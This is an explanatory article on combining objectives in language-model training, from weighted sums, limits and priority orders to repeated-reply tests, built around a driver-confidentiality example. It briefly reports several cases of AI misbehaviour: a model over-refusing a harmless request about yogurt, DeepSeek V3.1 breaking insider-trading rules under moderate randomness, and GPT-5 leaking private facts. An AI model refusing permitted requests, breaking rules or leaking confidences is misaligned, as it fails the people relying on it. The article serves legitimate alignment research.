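The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The model trains to maximise

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d)

While the average cost is over the limit, the algorithm keeps raising λ, so harmful responses lose more reward. When the average is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. At any moment, the model is training on a weighted sum whose preference weights the algorithm sets.

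Suppose the haulage company wants as much confidentiality as possible with an average disclosure score of at least 0.4. The model then trains on

confidentiality + λ × (disclosure − 0.4)

Silence scores 1 − 0.4λ and disclosure scores 0.6λ, so silence is better when λ is below 1 and disclosure when it is above 1. The poorly working referral is never best. The policy that meets the limit with the least loss of confidentiality again chooses at random, staying silent 60 per cent of the time and disclosing 40 per cent.

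A limit of 0.4 on every reply gives a different result. It rules out silence and the hint, leaving the referral and disclosure, and the referral protects confidentiality better. If the company raises the limit to 0.5, the poorly working referral also fails and the assistant has to disclose. A limit on each reply therefore gives a clear decision as long as some reply meets it. No reply qualifies if the company requires at least 0.5 on both duties while the doctor has a month's waiting list.

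Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of average limits "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5, which is within the limit even though the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer.

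Their method, RePO, counts costs below zero as zero, so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. The table shows how each method performed, according to the same kind of cost model that supplied the training signal.

| Model | Method | Average cost | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23% |
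| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 9% |

Both Safe RLHF models were well within the limit on average, but a substantial share of their responses broke it. GPT-4 also rated RePO's models safer on a different set of prompts. It classified 72 per cent of answers from RePO's Alpaca model as safe, compared with 51 per cent for Safe RLHF.

RePO still allows some violations, partly because its penalty weight, λ, is capped. In the driver example with a limit of 0.4, silence falls short by 0.4 and so scores 1 − 0.4λ, while the referral scores 0.45. Silence scores higher until λ passes about 1.4. If the developer caps λ below that, the trained model will keep breaking the limit.

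Training may fail to meet even a limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model will satisfy its limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the limit on the average with one that holds with high statistical confidence, or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises a main objective with lower bounds on the others. Its method makes limits easier to use because it learns directly from pairs of responses, with no separate reward model.

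### Putting one duty first

In a strict priority, or lexicographic, order, the second objective matters only when options tie on the first. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the definition to any number of objectives by ranking two lists of scores according to the first objective on which they differ.

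They connect this order to the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, one number per outcome is enough to represent them. One condition, continuity, requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that dropping this condition leads to lexicographic order.

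Shakerinava and colleagues drop it for unacceptably unsafe outcomes. Under their "safety first" condition, any chance of such an outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative.

In general, no fixed preference weights can reproduce a strict priority for disclosure over confidentiality. If disclosure has a preference weight of 0.99, improving it by 0.001 adds about 0.001 to the weighted sum, while losing confidentiality completely subtracts 0.01, so confidentiality wins. A preference weight of 0.9999 reverses that result, but an improvement of 0.00001 in disclosure would still lose. For any preference weight below 1, the weighted sum wrongly favours confidentiality when the improvement in disclosure is small enough.

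In the driver example, a strict priority gives a clear but crude decision. If disclosure comes first, the assistant tells the manager about the blackouts, even if the doctor could see the driver that day. A referral that works well scores 0.8 for confidentiality and 0.6 on the first duty, but the 0.8 is ignored because disclosure scores higher on the first duty. If confidentiality comes first, the assistant always keeps silent.

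A strict priority order works worst when the options barely differ on the first duty. Suppose a driver tells the assistant in confidence that they are getting divorced. Stress makes an accident very slightly more likely, so silence scores 0.999 on disclosure and telling the manager scores 1. If disclosure comes first, the assistant tells the manager about the divorce. Almost any fact about a person has some tiny bearing on how well they drive, so the assistant would keep almost nothing secret. Learned rewards make this worse because their scores almost never tie exactly, so random noise in the first reward would decide nearly every case.

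The usual fix is to treat small differences as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that gives each objective an acceptable amount of slack. With a slack of 0.4 on disclosure, the assistant keeps the divorce secret. It refers the manager to the doctor when the referral works well, and discloses the blackouts when the referral works badly. These decisions are sensible, but the rule has become a limit of 0.6 on each reply, and the company has to justify that number as it would a preference weight.

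Two methods bring priorities into language model training. One of them, *SPA* (2025), puts harmlessness before helpfulness. It has a model produce and refine varied answers, builds pairs that reflect this priority, and trains on those pairs. This only approximates a strict order, since the training makes the better answer more likely without ruling out the worse one.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, combine specialists in correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. For each response the model writes, the method checks the objectives in order of priority and trains the model on corrections from the specialist for the first one that falls short. It removes any part of those corrections that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist. In their tests, this ordering protected the top-priority abilities better than choosing specialists at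 random or using the existing methods they compared. The technique suits the conflict between correctness and brevity because correctness clearly comes first.

For other pairs of objectives, the order itself may be hard to justify. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that users would struggle to defend preference weights such as 0.8 and 0.2, but that for some objectives they would find it no easier to say which comes first. Professional codes put confidentiality first in ordinary cases but often let disclosure override it in the most dangerous ones, so no single order matches these codes.

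### Letting the facts choose the duty

A conditional reward depends on the situation as well as on the reply:

reward = confidentiality score, if the trigger is not met

reward = disclosure score, if the trigger is met

The trigger might be that the driver's condition could cause a crash at any moment. A skin complaint doesn't meet this trigger, so silence gets a reward of 1 and disclosure gets 0. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, silence becomes about 22,000 times as likely as disclosure. Blackouts meet the trigger, so disclosure becomes about 22,000 times as likely as silence.

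This simple version gives confidentiality no weight once the danger passes the trigger, so the assistant discloses the blackouts even when the referral works well. Professional rules usually limit disclosure to what is necessary. A developer can copy this by using a limit above the trigger, so the assistant picks the most discreet reply that still protects other road users.

A conditional reward depends on a correct reading of the facts. Near the threshold where the condition applies, a small error in judging the danger reverses the decision, whereas in a weighted sum it would change the score only slightly. People may also have a reason to lie about the facts. For example, if the assistant tells doctors more than it tells managers, a manager can claim to be a doctor to get the extra information.

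A learned condition can be wrong without anyone noticing during training. *GIFT* (2026) describes robots that should learn to pack art supplies but instead learn to pack paintbrushes, because the examples contained paintbrushes. A language model might likewise learn to keep quiet whenever a prompt contains the word "doctor".

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) offers a partial remedy for robots by separating a person's lasting preferences from how much each feature matters in a given context. For example, when a stove gets hot, the person cares about safety as much as before, but distance from the stove matters more. In a study with 12 participants, people could teach a robot their own contextual preferences this way. The approach suits a danger that gradually becomes more important, but is less suited to a role that creates or removes a duty.

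### A company doctor

A company doctor has duties to the patient and to the employer. Suppose the rules for three roles are as follows.

| Role | Driver has a skin complaint | Driver has blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own doctor | Tells the company nothing | Tells the driver to stop driving, and informs others only if the driver refuses |
| The employer's medical adviser | Reports nothing, because it doesn't affect driving | Reports the blackouts |
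| Company doctor | Tells the company nothing | Tells the company that the driver is unfit to drive, but not why |

Unlike the other two, the company doctor must also explain before the examination what the company will learn from it.

Now suppose a developer trains a model on the first two roles and then uses it as a company doctor. Let a be 1 if the model owes duties to the patient and 0 if not, and let b be the same for the employer. The right reward has three parts:

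reward = a × (patient reward) + b × (employer reward) + a × b × (adjustment for holding both roles)

The model trained with a = 1 and b = 0, and with a = 0 and b = 1. Because a × b is zero in both settings, the adjustment doesn't affect training, and the model could learn both roles perfectly without learning anything about the adjustment.

Whether leaving out the adjustment matters depends on how the patient reward scores a report that says only "unfit to drive". Suppose it gives the report 0.7, because the diagnosis stays hidden, and the employer reward gives it 0.9. The total is 1.6, compared with 1 for silence or full disclosure, so adding the rewards selects the right reply. But a patient's own doctor normally shouldn't report to the employer at all, so the patient reward may well give the report 0. The total is then 0.9, which is lower than for silence or full disclosure. The adjustment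 has to reflect that the driver came to the examination knowing the company would receive a report, so the report no longer breaks a confidence.

A large language model will also have been trained on text about company doctors before any reward training, and may act correctly for that reason. Role training alone does not ensure this. For a model that takes preference weights as input, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the standard goal as maximising the average reward over the settings drawn during training. A combined role that never comes up in training does not affect that average, so the model can behave in any way in that role without lowering its score.

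The closest published tests leave this question open. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) tested a role-playing model on films and characters that were not in its training data. The model averaged 72.7, compared with 70.6 for a model trained only on example answers. This suggests that role training can carry over to new roles of the same kind, but each test involved only one character, so no roles could conflict.

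*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conflicts between roles without training them on such conflicts. Its more than 13,000 scenarios involve 65 social roles and vary how urgent each role's demands are. The models' decisions depended mostly on which roles they favoured and much less on urgency. Such a model might treat a company doctor as simply a doctor and keep the blackouts secret, however dangerous they were. The tested models were those available in 2025, and later ones may respond better to the situation.

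### Why a trigger defeats interpolation

Developers often hope that a model trained at a few settings will behave sensibly at the settings in between. This assumes that the right behaviour changes gradually. If it can change only a little between neighbouring settings, a model that is right at both can't be far wrong between them. Error bounds for models conditioned on preference weights depend on this kind of smoothness.

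The assumption fails when a rule has a trigger. Suppose a model has learned to keep quiet at a danger score of 0.2 and to disclose at 0.8, and its probability of disclosing rises linearly between them. If the rule requires disclosure only from 0.6 upwards, the model should never disclose at 0.59, but it does so 65 per cent of the time. At 0.61 it should always disclose, but it fails to 32 per cent of the time. Training on further cases at 0.55 and 0.65 would confine the errors to a narrower band, but the model would still disclose about half the time just below the trigger.

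Some training methods build the assumption of gradual change into the model. Ambadkar and colleagues penalise a policy unless the difference in its behaviour at two nearby sets of preference weights is proportional to the distance between them. This stops the policy from ignoring its preference weights. But a policy that follows a trigger should change completely at the trigger and hardly change on either side of it, and the penalty discourages this. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the main reward to override the penalty when only a few separate behaviours are any good. In their experiments they multiplied the penalty by only 0.01.

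The same problem arises when a model moves between roles. A model whose behaviour changes smoothly from that of the driver's own doctor to that of the employer's adviser might report the blackouts half the time at the midpoint. A company doctor has both sets of duties, and the role changes what one set requires, so it isn't halfway between the other two.

### The case for weighted sums

A weighted sum has practical advantages over all these alternatives. It works with any training algorithm that accepts a single reward, and its weights directly give the exchange rate between objectives. With preference weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a point on the first objective is worth 1.5 points on the second. The alternatives also require someone to choose settings, such as reference responses, limits, slack and triggers, whose effects can be harder to predict than those of weights.

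Some failures that look like faults of the weighted sum come from how training applies it. Ambadkar and colleagues kept fixed preference weights but applied them later in each PPO update, after separately normalising each objective's advantages and limiting its update. In simulation, this raised the hypervolume by 6 per cent for a hopper robot and 25 per cent for a four-legged robot, and multiplied it by 2.5 for a humanoid. About half of the humanoid's gain came from the separate normalising.

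Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also gives limited theoretical support for a weighted sum. Under the theorem, anyone who accepts the four conditions can represent their preferences with one number per outcome, averaged over cases, but that number need not be a weighted sum of the scores. For example, multiplying the confidentiality and disclosure scores within each reply also gives one number per outcome, and it ranks the poorly working referral above both extremes.

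The theorem does count against using max-min on averages. One of its conditions, independence, implies that if silence and disclosure are equally good, a coin flip between them is no better than either. Max-min on averages violates this condition because it gives silence and disclosure 0 each and the coin flip 0.5. Someone who thinks a lottery can be fairer than a direct choice would reject independence, but a company that only wants good replies has no reason to.

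People also accept continuity in much of ordinary life. A haulage company that put road safety strictly first would never send out a lorry, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal crash. Real companies accept a small risk in order to make deliveries, and a weighted sum can represent that trade if its scores measure the risk and the benefit accurately. It can also represent the trade between a summary's length and its completeness, where no particular length or level of completeness counts as a breach.

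One assistant can combine the two approaches. A trigger can determine whether the assistant must warn the manager, and a limit can set the minimum the warning must contain. A weighted sum can then balance the message's brevity, clarity and tact.

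## Predicting and testing whether two objectives can be blended

A developer who knew in advance which objectives blend well could use a weighted sum for those and triggers and limits for the rest. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried to predict which objectives blend well from two measurements that take little compute and are made before training. The measurements worked for some objectives and failed for others. Neither can identify an all-or-nothing duty, because that requires testing the model's individual replies.

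### Training directly on preference pairs

Tsoi and Dönmez used multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023). It is meant to produce the same policy as reward mixing, but it learns from pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning. Let w be the preference weight on helpfulness, with the rest on one other objective. The derivation has four steps.

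1. Rearrange the formula for the best policy under reward mixing. A response's mixed reward equals β × ln(policy probability / reference probability), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.
2. Compare two responses to one prompt. The constant cancels, so the gap between their mixed rewards is β × d, where d is the difference between their two logarithms.
3. That gap also equals w × (helpfulness gap) + (1 − w) × (gap on the other objective). Solving for the helpfulness gap gives

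   helpfulness gap = (β × d − (1 − w) × other gap) / w

4. The helpfulness gap determines the probability that a person finds one response more helpful, just as in reward-model training. MODPO adjusts the language model's parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

A separate reward model supplies the gap on the other objective. Suppose w is 0.5 and training has just started, so d is 0. If the response that people found more helpful scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, the formula already gives their choice a probability of 88 per cent, so training changes little. If it scores 2 points higher, the formula gives their choice only 12 per cent, and training pushes that response up about seven times as strongly as in the first case.

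Zhou and colleagues used MODPO to train one model for helpfulness and harmlessness in about 4 hours of GPU time, compared with about 14 for reward mixing, and got trade-offs at least as good. MODPO assumes that preferences combine linearly, which they acknowledge may not be true of real preferences. Like reward mixing, it also tends to produce models that stay silent or disclose at random.

### Two measurements before training

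The *conflict rate* is the share of response pairs on which the two objectives prefer different responses. Ties don't count. Computing the rate requires only the training data.

For the *score correlation*, the reference model answers each test prompt once, and a reward model scores every answer on both objectives. A correlation near 1 means the two scores rise and fall together. Because there is only one answer per prompt, the correlation compares answers to different prompts. Answers to easy questions may score well on both objectives and answers to hard ones badly, which would produce a high correlation even if the more helpful answer to any given question was usually less honest.

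Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, had already shown that the conflict rate affects training. They built equal-sized training sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the pairs conflicted. More conflict gave worse results on both objectives, with MODPO and with rewarded soups made from DPO specialists. But less conflict narrowed the range of behaviour that changing the preference weight could produce. Deleting the conflicting pairs isn't a good remedy. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that this lowered the average reward in all nine settings tested.

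When objectives hardly conflict, changing their weights has little effect on the model's behaviour. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes an experiment with two reward models for summaries, one for quality and one for faithfulness, that ranked responses almost independently. A model trained across the range of preference weights wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting.

### Seven pairs of objectives

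Each of the seven pairs combined helpfulness with another objective. Four of these other objectives came from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and three from UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. For verbosity, Tsoi and Dönmez trained towards both longer and shorter answers, so the table has eight rows. They trained at five or six preference weights and used the reward model ArmoRM to score one answer to each of 400 new prompts.

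| Objective paired with helpfulness | Ratings | Conflict rate | Correlation | Preference weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human | 0.03 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | Human | 0.07 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | Human | 0.20 | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | Human | 0.23 | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | Human | 0.77 | 0.16 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.85 | None |
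| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.88 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | None |

The last column seems to leave out gains too small to distinguish from noise. For complexity, average helpfulness rose at all five preference weights, but at two of them it rose only from 0.621 to 0.626.

On the human-rated data, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness did not trade off, since training for correctness raised helpfulness from 0.62 to 0.70 even with a preference weight of 0.1 on helpfulness. Concision and helpfulness did. Answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.57 for helpfulness at a preference weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, and averaged 217 words and scored 0.70 at 0.8. The two measurements disagreed about concision. The correlation was slightly positive, but the conflict rate correctly predicted the trade-off.

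Neither measurement reflects every choice that affects the outcome. When Tsoi and Dönmez discarded training pairs longer than 512 tokens rather than 2,048, both measurements for correctness stayed almost the same. But at preference weights of 0.6 and above on helpfulness, the trained models now scored slightly below the reference model on both objectives.

The prediction failed on the GPT-4-rated data. The objectives had seemed compatible from the measurements, yet every model got worse on the objective paired with helpfulness. The models had started to ramble, giving answers of up to about 970 words that nearly always repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with repetition restricted, answers were 59 per cent shorter on average, and scores rose by 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.13 for the other objective. The HelpSteer models' answers also shrank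 by about half, but their scores hardly changed.

With repetition restricted, average scores for helpfulness, honesty and following instructions were higher than the reference model's at every preference weight. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.60 to between 0.54 and 0.57. Length and repetition therefore account for much, but not all, of the failed prediction. The new answers also differed in wording and content, so the experiment can't show whether they were better or whether ArmoRM simply scores repetitive text lower.

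These results come from one training run per setting and one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset (Llama 2 for HelpSteer and Alpaca for UltraFeedback, both from 2023). ArmoRM was trained on data that included both datasets. Using reward models as judges can also hide serious faults. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes models that refused to list the health benefits of yogurt when the setting favoured harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different one gave them lower scores.

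### Averaged models against directly trained ones

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether parameter averaging can replace training at intermediate preference weights. They trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, with preference weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For a target weight such as 0.3, they averaged the parameters of the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4, then compared the result with a model trained directly at 0.3. In the table, a higher reward means more helpful answers and a higher cost means more harmful ones.

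| Target | Reward, direct | Reward, averaged | Cost, direct | Cost, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

The mean gap was 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. These means exclude the target of 0.5, where one of the rival methods already had a directly trained model. Including it would lower them to 0.90 and 0.97. Across the full range of targets, reward rises by 10.7 and cost by 15.6, so the published gaps are about 10 and 8 per cent of those increases. Using the nearest trained model gave a similar gap in reward, 1.06, but about twice the gap in cost, 2.32.

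The largest reward gap, 2.06, was at 0.9. The directly trained model there scored 4.75, lower than both its neighbours (5.80 at 0.8 and 8.48 at 1). Every averaged model in the experiment scored between its neighbours, so averaging was unlikely to match this low score.

That gap may be due more to the directly trained model than to averaging. The model trained at 0.8 was more helpful and less harmful than the one trained at 0.9. At targets of 0.1 and 0.7, a neighbouring model also beat the directly trained one on both scores. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, and only repeated runs would show how much of each gap comes from averaging. Tsoi and Dönmez tested only averages halfway between two models.

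### Why the measurements miss all-or-nothing duties

The conflict rate measures how often two objectives prefer different responses, and the correlation measures whether their scores move together, but neither measures whether a response in the middle would be any good. Suppose a dataset contains summaries whose scores for completeness and brevity always add up to 1. The objectives disagree about every pair of summaries with different scores, so the conflict rate is 1 and the correlation is −1. Both values are the same for a dataset of two replies about the driver with blackouts, silence at (1, 0) and disclosure at (0, 1), but only the summaries allow a sensible compromise.

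A high conflict rate can also mean that the best replies are missing from the data. If no example refers the manager to the company doctor, every pair compares silence with disclosure. Li and colleagues filled such gaps by having a model write and revise new responses until one beat both members of a conflicting pair on both objectives. On a safety dataset where 54 per cent of pairs conflicted, training on these responses raised the average reward by 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 points for harmlessness.

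A dataset with a low conflict rate can still contain a rare but serious conflict. If one pair in a thousand involves a secret that is dangerous to keep, those pairs can add at most 0.001 to the rate. Shen and colleagues found that helpfulness and honesty support each other in some examples and conflict in others, so one figure for the whole dataset can mislead. *GD²PO* (2026) reports that the amount of conflict can also change during training. Measuring it later may not help much, since *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) finds only moderate, inconsistent links between conflict and the eventual trade-off across 63 training configurations of models that both interpret and generate images.

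Scoring the finished models as Tsoi and Dönmez did would also fail to show whether a model chooses randomly between two behaviours, because they turned the randomness off and took only one answer per prompt.

### A test of single replies

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some constraints act as vetoes, and that developers should check whether those constraints hold under pressure instead of measuring average helpfulness. A test for the driver's assistant could work as follows.

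1. Write cases that differ in the facts that ought to matter, such as how dangerous the driver's condition is. Decide beforehand what would fulfil each duty in each case, and add several rewordings.
2. Train or average models at preference weights across the whole range.
3. Put each case to each model at least ten times, in separate conversations, with the same amount of randomness as in real use.
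4. Score every reply on each duty and keep all the scores, not just their mean. In a long conversation, score each message as well, because a later message can't take back a secret. Mertens and colleagues consider step-by-step scoring appropriate when a dangerous combination matters at the moment it occurs.
5. Sort the replies into the five kinds of intermediate behaviour described earlier, and see how they change with the preference weight.

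| Behaviour | Replies at a middle preference weight | Likely effect of moving the preference weight |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response | Scores cluster around one middle value | The whole cluster shifts gradually |
| Coin flip | Both extremes, even in the same case | One extreme becomes more common in every case |
| Splice | One part serves each duty and breaks the other | Replies with both parts become more or less common |
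| Case rule | Both extremes, but only one in any given case | The trigger moves, and only cases near it change |
| Third option | A new element, such as the company doctor | The new element disappears towards either end |

The randomness setting can greatly affect test results. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested DeepSeek V3.1 on a scenario with an incentive for insider trading. The model broke the rules in 5 per cent of runs with randomness set to zero and in 53 per cent at a moderate setting.

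### One hundred drivers

Suppose 100 drivers have each told the assistant about a health condition in confidence. Fifty conditions are mild and should stay secret, and 50 are dangerous enough that the manager must know. Two models each reply ten times about each driver, giving 1,000 replies per model. Silence scores 1 for confidentiality and 0 for disclosure, and telling the manager scores the reverse. The first model decides each reply by a fair coin flip, and the second discloses only dangerous conditions. The counts below for the first model are expected values, and results from a real test would vary around them.

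| | Coin flipper | Rule follower |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidentiality score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average disclosure score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replies scoring (1, 0) | 500 | 500 |
| Replies scoring (0, 1) | 500 | 500 |
| Mild conditions disclosed, out of 500 replies | 250 | 0 |
| Dangerous conditions disclosed, out of 500 replies | 250 | 500 |
| Drivers about whom all ten replies agree | 0 | 100 |
| Chance that two replies about the same driver agree | 50% | 100% |

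Both models have the same average scores and the same overall spread of scores. The spread would distinguish either of them from a model that always gave a reply scoring 0.5 on each duty. To tell the two models apart, we can check whether repeated replies about the same driver agree.

The counts for mild and dangerous conditions then show whether the rule depends on the right fact. A model that disclosed whenever the manager sounded worried would also give the same answer each time a case was repeated. If managers sounded worried about half the drivers in each group, it would disclose 250 times in both, just like the coin flipper. Asking about the same drivers in different words would reveal that its answers depend on the manager's tone.

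Another check is to change the preference weight. Suppose the 100 conditions instead have danger scores from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a model follows the case rule that a weighted sum can produce. It discloses when danger exceeds w / (1 − w), where w is now the preference weight on confidentiality. Lowering w from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the trigger from about 0.667 to about 0.429. The model discloses 58 conditions instead of 34, and all 24 new disclosures have danger scores between the old and new triggers. A coin flipper with the same totals would spread its extra disclosures over all 100 drivers, including those with the mildest conditions.

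Ten repetitions are plenty for detecting a model that chooses between two replies with equal probability, since it would give ten identical replies for only one driver in 512 on average. They are too few for detecting rare breaches. A model that reveals a secret 5 per cent of the time would keep it in all ten replies about 60 per cent of the time, and the test would need 59 repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach.

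### What repeated questions have found

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, ran a similar test on confidentiality. They gave models roughly 147 facts about each of ten invented people and had them write messages on those people's behalf, for example to a landlord or a bank. Each message required some of the facts, while others were inappropriate to share. Over 40 tasks, GPT-5 leaked 9.6 per cent of the facts inappropriately at least once. When it wrote every message five times, the share rose to 25.1 per cent.

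If GPT-5 had followed a fixed rule, repeated rounds would have leaked no additional facts. If every fact had had the same independent 9.6 per cent chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would have leaked about 40 per cent of them. The result lies between the two, which suggests that GPT-5 leaked some facts consistently and others by chance.

Training can reduce such leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to judge what each context allows kept the five-run figure below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent before that training. A model that revealed nothing would score even better, so Mireshghallah and colleagues also measure how many of the necessary facts each message includes.

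A simpler measure is the share of runs that give a model's most common answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports medians of 63 to 84 per cent for moral questions about healthcare, with ten runs each. On a question with two possible answers, choosing by fair coin flip would average 62 per cent over ten runs, so a result in the sixties would not be evidence that the model follows a rule.

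Libert and colleagues used a measure designed to avoid mistaking a trigger for a coin flip. They put nine models in three scenarios, each with five levels of stakes and five wordings, and ran every combination 100 times. With p as the share of runs at one level in which the model takes a given action, their score is

decisiveness = 1 − 4 × average of p × (1 − p) over the levels

Applying this separately to mild and dangerous conditions gives the rule follower 1 and the coin flipper 0. Pooling all the drivers first would give both models 0.

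In one scenario, an agent for a financial service had to choose between telling a customer about its data policy and sending a link. Six of the nine models scored below 0.2. Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produced opposite decisions about half the time, but their score doesn't establish this, because they average over the five wordings before calculating it. A model that always disclosed under some wordings and never under others would also score low. This is plausible, since rewording alone changed how often one model acted by as much as 99 percentage points. Measuring how often runs with identical wording agree would settle the question.

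A model can consistently make the wrong decision. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the details, while Kimi K2.6 sent the link 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Claude still gave the details when the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. A test for the driver's assistant therefore needs cases in which a new fact should change the decision, such as when the driver has already agreed to stop driving. Libert and colleagues also advise against using their scores as a training reward for now, because a model might raise its scores by following rigid rules.
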